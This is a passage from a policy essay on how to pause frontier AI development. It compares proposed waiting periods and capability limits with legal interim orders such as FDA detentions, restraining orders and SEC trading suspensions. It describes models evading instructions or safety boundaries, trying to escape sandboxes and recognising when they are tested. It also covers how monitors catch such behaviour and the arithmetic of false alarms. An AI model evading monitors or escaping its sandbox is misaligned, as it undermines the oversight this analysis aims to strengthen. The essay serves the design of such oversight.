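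OpenAI already has a planned stop inside the company. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says that the company introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before broader internal use. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. A stop at this stage makes sense because employees may give a model access to the company's code and systems long before the public can use it. Lehane doesn't give a pass mark or say who decides whether the model passes. If the team that trained the model made that decision, the evaluation would lack the independence that Criterion X requires of nuclear inspections.

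OpenAI's leaders set out their proposal for industry-wide capability limits in two essays in November. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to track how well their models predict text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he reports the company's log-perplexity scores, where lower is better. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and log-perplexity is the average of −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

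GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the average probability passes one half, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse in that range, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

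Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and commit not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. They would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, this hold point ends only when developers reach the milestone, however long that takes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

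His measure also suits a stop of this kind because engineers can calculate a model's prediction error throughout pretraining, so they could see that they were approaching a limit and halt before reaching it. Many tests of dangerous capabilities work best on a finished model. A limit on computing power would also be easy to apply, but a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is the better guide, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A developer could therefore stay under a fixed limit on computing power and still build a much stronger model.

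Pachocki acknowledges that the score has several weaknesses. It ignores progress after pretraining, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will mean larger jumps in ability. A limit that is slightly too generous could therefore allow much more capable models. OpenAI also measured its scores on internal code that rivals don't have, which makes comparison between companies difficult. Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

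Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included his idea in a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that the limits could change as safeguards and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also cite the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

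The designs lead to different results if the party responsible for checking does nothing.

| Design | What lets work go on | If the checking party does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial hold point | A signed release | Work stays stopped |
| Industrial witness point | An inspection, or the inspector's absence after notice | Work goes on |
| Amodei's waiting period | The end of 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends them | The model can help build its successor |
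| annawang's waiting period | The end of a fixed period after the developer files the hash | Internal use can begin |
| Pachocki's limit | An agreed milestone in monitoring | Developers stay below the limit |

### Are the waits too short?

Some critics think the proposed waits would barely slow AI down. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In his first essay on the subject in September, Amodei hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

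The delay to research is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a company finishes a new model every 90 days and each one has to wait 90 days, one model comes out of its wait as the next goes in, so researchers always use a model one generation behind the newest.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives similar figures. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, he expects AI that fully automates AI research to arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Lifland describes these figures as medians of wide distributions. They come from his group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's results. He supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and he would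 prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of 14 days so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would delay those capabilities by less than 84 days, because some research would continue during each wait.

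Amodei responds that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor at once, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. His argument is about time for testing, which a forecast of when superintelligence arrives doesn't measure. If evaluators find a serious fault on day 10, the wait was useful even though it hardly changed the arrival date. But the argument depends on how much evaluators can find in 14 days, and Anthropic's experiment is too new to show that. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique before it matters more.

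### Are they too long?

The opposite objection is that rivals will use the time. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic's 14-day period applies only to Anthropic, whereas the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would apply to all frontier developers in the United States. The law would therefore largely prevent US rivals from using the time, but it would not stop Chinese developers from doing so.

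ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than many people think. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If US companies held back their public releases, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or widen.

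This reply applies less well to Amodei's proposal than to a delay in releases. His rule restricts how companies use new models in their own research, but they could still release a model during the wait. ChinaTalk considers limits on using AI in research separately, and expects them to reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. A long extension would be harder to defend on these estimates than the initial 60 days.

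### Who decides, and who can afford to comply

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator itself. Freedom Bunker reports his view that Amodei writes pages on making AI trustworthy but nothing on doing the same for the officials who could shut it down, which makes the regulator a single point of failure. An official might extend a wait to punish a company or protect a favoured rival, and the open-ended discretion in Amodei's proposal would make that hard to challenge. Amodei wants an administrative process for decisions to block a model, which would help if it also covered extensions. Lifland concedes that government control has "many huge problems" and that contested judgments are unavoidable, but he still prefers it to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

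Le Pogam also thinks rules for the largest developers would let those companies write the terms and shut out competitors. Lehane replies that the requirements should cover only the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier and exempt start-ups and researchers nowhere near it. That exemption wouldn't help a laboratory trying to reach the frontier, which, as Tech Trenches points out, would face the same testing and evaluation costs as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. The waiting period itself may be less of a barrier. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's version does, the leader has to wait but a challenger that is catching up doesn't.

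Tech Trenches' other complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic checks the 14-day wait. The company decides when a model advances the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Amodei has suggested that an outside evaluator could judge which work is exempt, but Anthropic has not said that anyone will log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log. Filing a hash with an auditor would fix the date the wait began. The auditor would also need records of every use of the model during those two weeks to know whether the company kept to the wait.

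## The first bar: how weak a warning may start a brief stop

When a stop does depend on a warning, someone has to decide how weak that warning may be. Food inspectors in the United States have worked under two different standards. If they find suspect food, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order its owner to hold it where it is, without asking a judge first. This order, called an administrative detention, gives the agency time to decide whether to ask a court to have the food seized.

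### How Congress lowered the bar for detaining food

Congress gave FDA the power to detain food in 2002, in a law against bioterrorism. An officer then needed "credible evidence or information" that the food threatened serious harm or death to people or animals. According to FDA's *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food* (2011), the agency had never used the power when Congress rewrote the test. Since July 2011, an officer has needed only "reason to believe" that the food is adulterated or misbranded. Food is adulterated if, for example, it contains a contaminant or comes from a filthy warehouse, and misbranded if its label is false or incomplete.

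The new wording requires less evidence, and the claim to be supported is less alarming. The change of claim probably matters more. Rat droppings around sacks of flour are good evidence that the warehouse is filthy, but little evidence of whether anyone who eats the bread will die. An AI developer could lower its first bar in the same way, by having its engineers stop a run when they have reason to believe that the model has broken a sandbox rule, without needing evidence that it is about to cause serious harm.

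Food companies asked FDA to explain what "reason to believe" meant, and to let only the agency's commissioner or two of its centre directors authorise a detention. FDA refused both requests in its final rule, *Criteria Used To Order Administrative Detention of Food* (2013), replying that each decision depends on its facts and that internal checks would keep its district offices consistent. The agency seems too optimistic about consistency, since American judges disagree widely about what "reasonable suspicion" means.

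Other limits make up for the vague wording. A detention lasts at most 20 days, or 30 if FDA needs the extra time to start a court case. If the agency does nothing by then, the order lapses and the owner can sell the food. Owners can also appeal. *FDA Adopts Final Rule Authorizing Broad Authority to Detain Food* (2013), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the deadlines. The owner of perishable food has two days to appeal, and the owner of other food has ten but must ask for any hearing within four. If FDA grants a hearing, it takes place within two days. Under the regulation as FindLaw reproduces it, the detention ends if an appeal goes ahead without a hearing and the presiding official fails to rule within five days.

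Fresh fish would spoil during a 20-day hold, so perishable food also has a faster route to court. If FDA wants a court to order the food seized, it must normally send its recommendation to the Justice Department within four days of the detention order, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

### What officials did with the lower bar

FDA predicted that it would use the new power between 0 and 195 times a year. The upper figure was the highest number of medium-severity food recalls in any of the previous 14 years. An FDA official told Natural Products Insider that the agency had detained food six times by mid-2013, two years after the change. The first case, in autumn 2011, followed an inspection that found rodent droppings, a dead rodent and live insects around food. A few months later, FDA detained smoked salmon from a plant where inspectors had found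 the bacterium Listeria.

*Challenges Remain in FDA's Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2017), a later report by the inspector general of FDA's parent department, HHS, covers only detentions that followed serious inspection findings. From 2011 to 2015, FDA found significant violations in 1,535 inspections and ordered detention in five instances. It used letters or meetings to ask the company to correct the problem voluntarily in 73% of cases and took no action in 22%.

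With the lower bar, FDA therefore went from never using this power to using it rarely. Ricardo Carvajal, a former FDA lawyer, blamed the earlier disuse partly on the strict standard and partly on the alternatives, since companies usually recalled such dangerous food themselves or state officials blocked its sale. Those alternatives still existed after 2011. FDA's detention orders came an average of 0.2 months (about six days) after the inspection, compared with 3.1 months for court-ordered seizures and 8.9 months for injunctions, according to Food Safety News' *OIG says FDA needs to boost efficiency to meet federal law*. Some of that difference may be due to the kinds of cases involved, because FDA had most reason to choose detention when the food was about to leave the warehouse.

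But a low bar can't make an agency act quickly. In April 2012, FDA warned the supplement maker USPlabs about DMAA, a stimulant in its weight-loss and muscle-building products. The agency argued that DMAA was adulterated because no history of use or other evidence showed that it could reasonably be expected to be safe. That put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. FDA still took 14 months to detain the products, explaining that it first had to review the company's reply.

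Because the detention could last only 30 days, the Justice Department asked three federal courts to order seizures, and the judges found probable cause. USPlabs and the retailer GNC then agreed to destroy stock with a retail value of about $8.5 million. Within weeks, a military review concluded that DMAA had played no significant role in the deaths of four service members and appeared to carry a low risk for most healthy service members, though some people might be more vulnerable. FDA had received more than 100 reports of illness, including six deaths. Its case never depended on proving that DMAA had killed anyone, though people can still disagree about whether this was a false alarm.

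### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes, the company expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively clear a highest-priority alert in time. Uncertainty about such an alert is therefore enough to start a pause, whereas an FDA officer cannot detain a shipment without knowing something about it.

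Once the alert goes out, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who wants the work to continue. If "conclusively" means 95% sure, the activity can continue only if the chance of a real violation is below 5%. If the staff put that chance at 10%, they should pause, even though they think the alert is probably false. The work could have continued at 10% if those who wanted to stop it still had to show that a violation was more likely than not. OpenAI gives no percentage, so its teams have to decide how sure they need to be.

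The rule covers a large part of OpenAI's research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. After deciding on 7 August that the more advanced Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to all other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and the company pays this whether or not an alert goes off.

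The announcement doesn't say how long a pause lasts or what would allow work to restart. It also doesn't name one person who must order the pause, although three teams receive the alert. If each team assumes another will act, the 30 minutes could pass with the activity still running. A developer could prevent this by having the pause start automatically after 30 minutes unless a named person cancels it.

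### Pausing a session until someone looks

OpenAI already uses an automatic stop on a smaller scale, for single sessions in which a model works alone for hours or days. A monitor can pause the session and alert the user if it detects signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The user then examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The bar applies to the whole sequence of actions because a model can do something forbidden through steps that each look acceptable.

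Here the pause comes before the human check, so the model can't do further damage while people think. The stop is also very narrow, since only one session waits. Its weakness is that the user does the check. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, and may be tempted to let the model continue without checking carefully. For a suspected security breach, it would be safer to have a second person do the check.

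OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out. The test provides some evidence about missed hazards but almost none about false alarms, because it used only cases with a history of trouble. OpenAI calls the first version "deliberately conservative" and says it has since tuned the system to interrupt people less.

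### From suspicion to serious concern in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, weak evidence can start an inquiry without pausing any work. A scientific panel can send regulators a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* requires "reason to suspect" either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then assess the matter, including by demanding documents and testing the model.

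The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* reproduces the rule that an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of members, which is 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. "Reason to suspect" is a low bar for one expert, but 30 experts with good reasons still couldn't send an alert, whereas an on-call engineer can act alone at night.

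Article 93 sets a higher bar for compulsory safeguards. The Commission may call on a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", and it can fine a developer that refuses. "Substantiated" implies that the panel's suspicion isn't enough and that the evaluation has to add to it. The article also allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, but sets no separate evidence standard for this, requiring only that the step be necessary and appropriate.

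An alert therefore requires the developer to do some paperwork and testing, and a false alert does little damage. But the Act has no brief stop between its two evidence bars, so the model stays available while the Commission investigates, and Article 90 sets no deadline for the investigation.

| Rule | Evidence needed | What it starts | Is action optional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food detention since 2011 | Reason to believe the food is adulterated or misbranded | A hold of up to 20 or 30 days | Yes |
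| OpenAI's highest-priority alert | A likely violation that staff can't rule out in 30 minutes | A pause of unstated length | No, staff are expected to pause |
| OpenAI's session monitor | Signs that the model is evading a limit | A pause until the user has looked | The system can act by itself |
| EU scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | An inquiry | Yes |

The FDA's record suggests that whether officials are expected to act, or merely allowed to, matters as much as the evidence required. Congress allowed officials to act on weaker evidence, but they mostly kept sending letters instead. A developer that wants brief stops on weak warnings should make stopping the expected response and ask for reasons when someone decides to continue.

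### Why most alerts can be false

A rule like that will produce many false alarms. In its cost estimates for food, FDA assumed that up to 48% of detained products might turn out to be unadulterated, because it had later released that share of detained imports. An AI monitor could easily do worse, because it looks for something much rarer. Inspectors find significant violations in 1 to 2% of the food facilities they inspect each year, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities*, while a monitor may have to pick out a few bad sessions from many thousands.

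Suppose a company's models complete 100,000 sessions a month, and in 20 of them the model tries to escape its sandbox. The monitor flags 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 200 | 99,780 | 99,980 |
| Total | 218 | 99,782 | 100,000 |

The monitor correctly classifies 99.8% of harmless sessions, yet 11 out of 12 alerts are false. Harmless sessions are so common that even a 0.2% error rate produces more false alerts than there are real attempts.

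Now suppose every alert stops the whole training run for 30 minutes. At the $5 million a day used earlier, each stop costs about $104,000. Together, the 218 stops take 109 hours, or 15% of a 30-day month, and cost about $23 million, which is $1.3 million for each real attempt they catch. A company that fears a billion-dollar accident might well accept that disruption and expense.

If every alert stopped the run for 30 days, the first would use up the month, and it would probably be a false alarm. Stopping for all 218 would take almost 18 years and cost $1.8 billion for each real attempt caught. A company could not operate under such a rule, so it would switch off the monitor or teach its staff to explain alerts away.

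These figures leave out the cost of restarting. At the $2 million per restart given earlier, the half-hour stops would cost about $25 million for each real attempt caught, unless the company halted only the flagged session.

The company could instead make the monitor stricter. Suppose it wrongly flags only 0.02% of harmless sessions but catches only 60% of real attempts. The number of alerts falls to 32, of which 12 are real, but the monitor misses eight real attempts instead of two. Month-long stops would still cost $400 million per real attempt caught. The sensitive setting suits the half-hour stop, provided that people gather more evidence before they extend it.

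"Conclusively" can be a demanding standard. With the same numbers, an alert has a 91.7% chance of being false. If the staff must be 95% sure that an alert is false before dismissing it, the monitor's poor record isn't enough, so they have to pause if they learn nothing more in half an hour. If they must be 99% sure, they need evidence about nine times as likely to come from a harmless session as from a real attempt. Staff who have cleared 11 false alerts in a row may not check the twelfth closely enough to find that evidence.

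### Alarm fatigue and the reluctance to report

Hospitals have measured this problem, known as alarm fatigue, for years. In 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded the monitors in the hospital's intensive care units for a month and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the more than 12,000 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Researchers who filmed nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia found that the more needless alarms a nurse had faced in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. In laboratory experiments, most people answer an unreliable alarm about as often as it has been right, so they would ignore most alerts from a monitor that is right one time in 12.

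The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. The causes included fatigue and alarms that staff had turned off or set badly. An AI company's on-call team would face far fewer alerts than a nurse does, about seven a day in the example above. But each would take up to half an hour of skilled work, and some would come at night.

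The most direct remedy is to remove alarms that nobody needs to act on. Boston Medical Center did this on a heart ward by dropping warnings that duplicated more serious alarms and letting nurses adjust the limits for each patient. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the hospital reported no harm from missed events. One ward's results before and after a change are limited evidence, but they suggest that many alarms contribute nothing to safety. OpenAI's tuning of its session monitor has the same aim. A quieter monitor may be missing more violations, so the company has to measure both false alarms and missed violations. Airports measure baggage screeners' errors by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A developer could plant staged violations and record how many its monitor flags and how many of those its staff then allow.

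Some warnings depend on a person speaking up, and people often don't. In 2012, the same inspector general's office that audits FDA estimated that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff hadn't thought they were supposed to report the event. Clearer instructions could fix part of that. A developer can keep a general test such as "reason to suspect" and list examples that always meet it, like an unexplained connection to an outside server. FDA chose not to add that kind of explanation to its own rule.

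Fear of blame is harder to fix. In American aviation, pilots send reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the work station, then stops unless the leader has cleared the problem. The worker doesn't have to prove anything, and a mistaken pull does very little harm.

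Making a mistaken stop less damaging may not be enough to persuade people to order one. The FDA doesn't pay to store the food it detains, so a false alarm costs it little money, but it still preferred sending letters to detaining food. An engineer who stops a colleague's training run has to face that colleague the next day. She is more likely to stop the run if the company has told everyone in advance that it expects most brief stops to be false alarms.

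## The clock: deadlines, renewals and what happens at expiry

A pause that is meant to be brief because the evidence is weak needs some way to end. Courts, financial regulators, medical tribunals and food authorities all issue interim orders, which restrict a person or a product before the facts are settled. These orders differ in how long they last, who can renew them and on what evidence, and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

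### Fourteen days on one side's evidence

In American federal courts, someone who fears an imminent injury can ask for a temporary restraining order, and in an emergency the judge can issue it before the other side knows about the request. Rule 65 of the federal civil rules, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, allows this only if sworn facts "clearly show" that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could respond. Because the judge has heard from only one side, though, this first threshold is in practice close to a prima facie case.

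The order lapses after 14 days at most unless it is extended. Before then, the judge can extend it for "a like period" if there is good cause, and must put the reasons on record. A longer extension requires the consent of the restrained side.

The rule also prevents the party that obtained the order from relying on it without pursuing a longer one. The court must schedule a hearing on the longer order as early as possible, ahead of most other business, and must dissolve the existing order if that party doesn't pursue the longer one at the hearing. That party must also put up security to cover the other side's losses if the restraint turns out to be wrongful. The federal government is exempt from the security requirement, so a company that a federal agency wrongly restrains has no security to draw on.

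To keep the restraint in place, the party needs a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the court decides the case. The Supreme Court held in *Sampson v. Murray* (1974) that a restraining order extended past the limit in Rule 65 counts as a preliminary injunction and must meet the stricter standard for one.

Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) sets out the standard, which the Supreme Court stated in a dispute over naval sonar. The party seeking the injunction must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Environmental groups had argued that sonar exercises off southern California injured whales and dolphins, and the lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme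 Court called that too lenient. It lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged, mainly because the need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury to the animals.

One of those restrictions would have required the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship. The Navy already did this at 200 yards, so the shutdown area would have become more than 100 times as large. Officers testified that a training scenario could take days to develop, so each shutdown might waste several days of work. An AI training run has the same problem if its alarm is sensitive and restarting loses a lot of work.

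"Likely" would be a poor second bar for a very large hazard. With the invented costs used earlier, a 180-day stoppage is worthwhile at an 18% chance of a $10 billion harm, and few people would call 18% likely. Justice Ginsburg, who dissented, preferred a sliding scale on which a plaintiff with a very strong case could get an injunction on a lower likelihood of harm. Her scale adjusts the required likelihood to the strength of the legal case, not to the size of the harm as the break-even formula does. The majority noted that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years and was not starting a new activity with "completely unknown effects" on the environment. That remark doesn't create a lower bar, but it leaves some room to argue that courts should treat an unfamiliar AI system differently.

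### Thirty-seven orders in a row

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can suspend trading in a stock without a hearing if it believes this is necessary to protect investors and the public interest. In the 1970s, the law allowed this "for a period not exceeding ten days". In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the agency could issue a new ten-day order each time the old one ran out.

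In November 1973, the SEC suspended trading in the stock of a company called Canadian Javelin, apparently because the company had issued false or misleading press releases, and kept renewing the suspension until January 1975. Three months later, it suspended trading again after Canadian police began investigating alleged manipulation of the share price. This time it issued 37 consecutive orders, which halted trading from 29 April 1975 to 2 May 1976.

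Samuel Sloan owned 13 shares and had traded the stock heavily. When he challenged the first series of suspensions, an appeals court dismissed most of his claims as frivolous but took his objection to the repeated renewals seriously. By then the first series had ended and the second had begun, so the court sent him back to the SEC, which had offered him a hearing. The SEC didn't hold one. Sloan sued again in April 1976, and the suspensions stopped nine days later.

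The SEC then argued that the court didn't have enough facts to tell whether there was still a live dispute. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway, because a ten-day order, or even two in a row, always ends before judges can review it, and the justices thought this company's stock might well face more of them. A short time limit, which protects people from a long restraint, can therefore also keep a bad order from being reviewed.

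All nine justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its powers. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, read ten days as the maximum suspension for any "single set of circumstances". The SEC could suspend trading again if it discovered a second, unrelated scheme, but not by deciding every ten days that the old scheme was still worrying. The agency's lawyers had told the U.S. Supreme Court that each renewal followed a "separate and fresh review" of the current facts, but the majority concluded that even an honest review of the same circumstances could not justify another suspension.

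The SEC also argued that its power made little sense without renewals. If it could suspend trading again on discovering a new scheme 30 days later, it reasoned, it could surely do so on day ten, and nothing in the law expressly limited it to new schemes. The majority replied that a power to act on new discoveries doesn't imply a power to act without them. Elsewhere in the same law, Congress had required notice and an opportunity for a hearing for longer measures, such as suspending a stock's registration for up to 12 months. The ten-day suspension was meant to stop trading while the agency prepared one of those slower remedies.

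The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence. But it had asked a court for an injunction against Canadian Javelin when it began the first series of suspensions, so it evidently could prepare one. The majority added that if the SEC wanted to inform investors, it could publish its reasons on day ten and let them judge for themselves. The majority followed the wording of the law even though the SEC had renewed suspensions since 1944 and a Senate committee had accepted the practice in 1963.

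At the hearing, the SEC's lawyer offered three separate grounds for the second series: market manipulation, a change of management and missing financial reports. The majority doubted that these were independent. It pointed out that even if they were, 34 of the 37 orders had no new ground.

Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, thought the majority had been too gentle with the SEC. The agency had kept one stock suspended for 13 years. Its public notices nearly always repeated the same standard sentence about the public interest, and when it finally agreed to give Sloan a hearing, it required him to state under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong. Brennan wanted the SEC to give its reasons with every suspension, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a renewal rested on anything new. Justice Blackmun also thought that a year without reasons or a hearing went much too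 far, but he would have left the agency some room to renew in a real emergency, for example if it couldn't warn the public about a suspected manipulation within ten days.

An AI developer could adopt the same ban on renewals, but it would have to decide what counts as new. Another log entry from the same broken test adds nothing, but a second escape attempt by the model in a different test is new evidence about the old hazard. Under *Sloan*, the SEC would have to take such evidence to a court or a hearing instead of issuing another ten-day order. In a tiered stoppage, the developer would similarly take it to the review to see whether it meets the second bar.

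### How small renewals hide a large cost

A pause can keep being renewed even when every review is careful, because each review covers only a short period. In the earlier example, the pause costs $5 million a day, so another ten days cost $50 million. A reviewer who considers only those ten days, and expects them to avert half of the $10 billion harm, will renew the pause whenever the probability of the hazard is above 1%.

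Suppose the original warning left a 2% probability of harm and nobody has learned anything since. The stoppage passes every review, 37 in a row if nobody intervenes. By then the company has spent $1.85 billion to avert an expected $100 million of harm. Approving a single stop of 370 days would have required a probability of 37%.

A reviewer should judge each renewal by what the next ten days will add, such as the result of a test already running or a repair that engineers have nearly finished, rather than credit it with averting the same $5 billion loss again. If those days will add nothing, the choice is between restarting the work and justifying a long stop at its full cost.

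### After the suspension ends

The limit on a trading suspension is now ten business days. *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (1934) also lets the SEC close the whole market for up to 90 calendar days, unless the President disapproves. The majority in *Sloan* had told the agency to ask Congress if it needed more time. After the attacks of September 2001, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) proposed more time for a related power, the SEC's market emergency orders, lengthening them from 10 to 30 business days, and in some circumstances to 90 calendar days in all.

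The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that when a trading suspension ends, a stock listed on an exchange starts trading again at once. Over-the-counter stocks, which brokers trade through dealer networks, do not get their public price quotes back automatically. A broker must first review current information about the company and certify on a form that it is accurate, and the brokers' own regulator must usually process the form before quoting resumes. Until then, investors can trade only if they approach a broker themselves.

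The SEC therefore needs no further evidence to keep these quotes from resuming, because the burden of proof is now on whoever wants to restore them. If no broker will vouch for the company, its shares may be worthless, and a ten-day order will have done permanent damage without anyone proving fraud.

A developer could use the same split more deliberately. When a 72-hour stop expires, the training run might restart by default while the tool the model misused stays off until an engineer certifies the repair. Keeping one tool off is much less disruptive than keeping the run stopped, so weaker evidence can justify it.

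### Doctors under interim orders

Investigating a doctor takes far longer than ten days. In the United Kingdom, section 41A of the *Medical Act 1983* allows a tribunal to suspend a doctor's registration, or to set conditions such as supervised work, before a full hearing. The tribunal must be satisfied that the order is necessary to protect the public, or is otherwise in the public interest or the doctor's interests. It assesses risk and does not decide whether the allegations are true. Before making an order, the tribunal must give the doctor a chance to appear. The SEC did not give Canadian Javelin's shareholders that chance.

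An order can last up to 18 months. The tribunal must review it within six months and then at least every six months, and the doctor can ask for an earlier review once three months have passed since the last one. New evidence can also prompt a review at any time. The tribunal can lift the order, change its conditions, or replace a suspension with conditions that let the doctor do some work.

Once the order reaches its limit, the tribunal can't extend it. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, has to ask a court, which can add up to 12 months each time. If the GMC doesn't apply, the order expires. The Act doesn't limit the number of extensions, and two could keep a doctor out of work for three and a half years without a finding.

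The evidence standard barely rises over that time. In *GMC v Hiew* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a judge should apply the same criteria as for the original order, and that the GMC must show on the balance of probabilities that they are met. The judge considers the seriousness of the allegations, the risk to patients, the harm to the doctor and why the GMC hasn't finished the case. The safeguard comes mainly from giving the decision to a judge, who isn't responsible for the regulator's backlog of investigations. But if the regulator has good reasons for the delay, the doctor may stay suspended on much the same evidence as before.

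There are few figures on how long these orders last or what happens to doctors whom tribunals later clear. Employers have a related power to suspend hospital staff, and its use gives some indication. The National Audit Office found in 2003 that English hospital doctors whose suspensions lasted more than a month were away from work for 47 weeks on average. Employers normally keep paying staff they suspend, but a doctor whose registration is suspended under an interim order can't practise anywhere and may lose much more income. Section 41A provides no compensation for a doctor who is later cleared.

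The harm goes beyond money. A review for the GMC counted 28 doctors who died by suicide or suspected suicide while under investigation between 2005 and 2013. It covered investigations with and without interim orders, so it can't show what the orders contributed. Many of the doctors also had existing health problems. Still, people who design stoppages for companies should remember that a false alarm about a person does more harm than a delayed project.

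### A duty to look for the missing evidence

Unlike these rules, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, requires the authority that imposed a restraint to find out whether it was right. A country must normally base its import restrictions on a scientific assessment of the risk, but Article 5.7 makes a temporary exception when the evidence is insufficient.

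The leading case on the exception is the WTO's *Japan* (1999), which lawyers call *Japan – Agricultural Products II*. Japan feared that imported fruit would bring in the codling moth, whose larvae eat apples. According to the WTO's summary of the American complaint, Japan kept out each variety of a fruit until someone had tested the quarantine treatment on that variety, even if the treatment had already worked on others.

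The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled that a provisional measure must meet four conditions, all of them at once:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The country seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure accordingly within a reasonable period of time.

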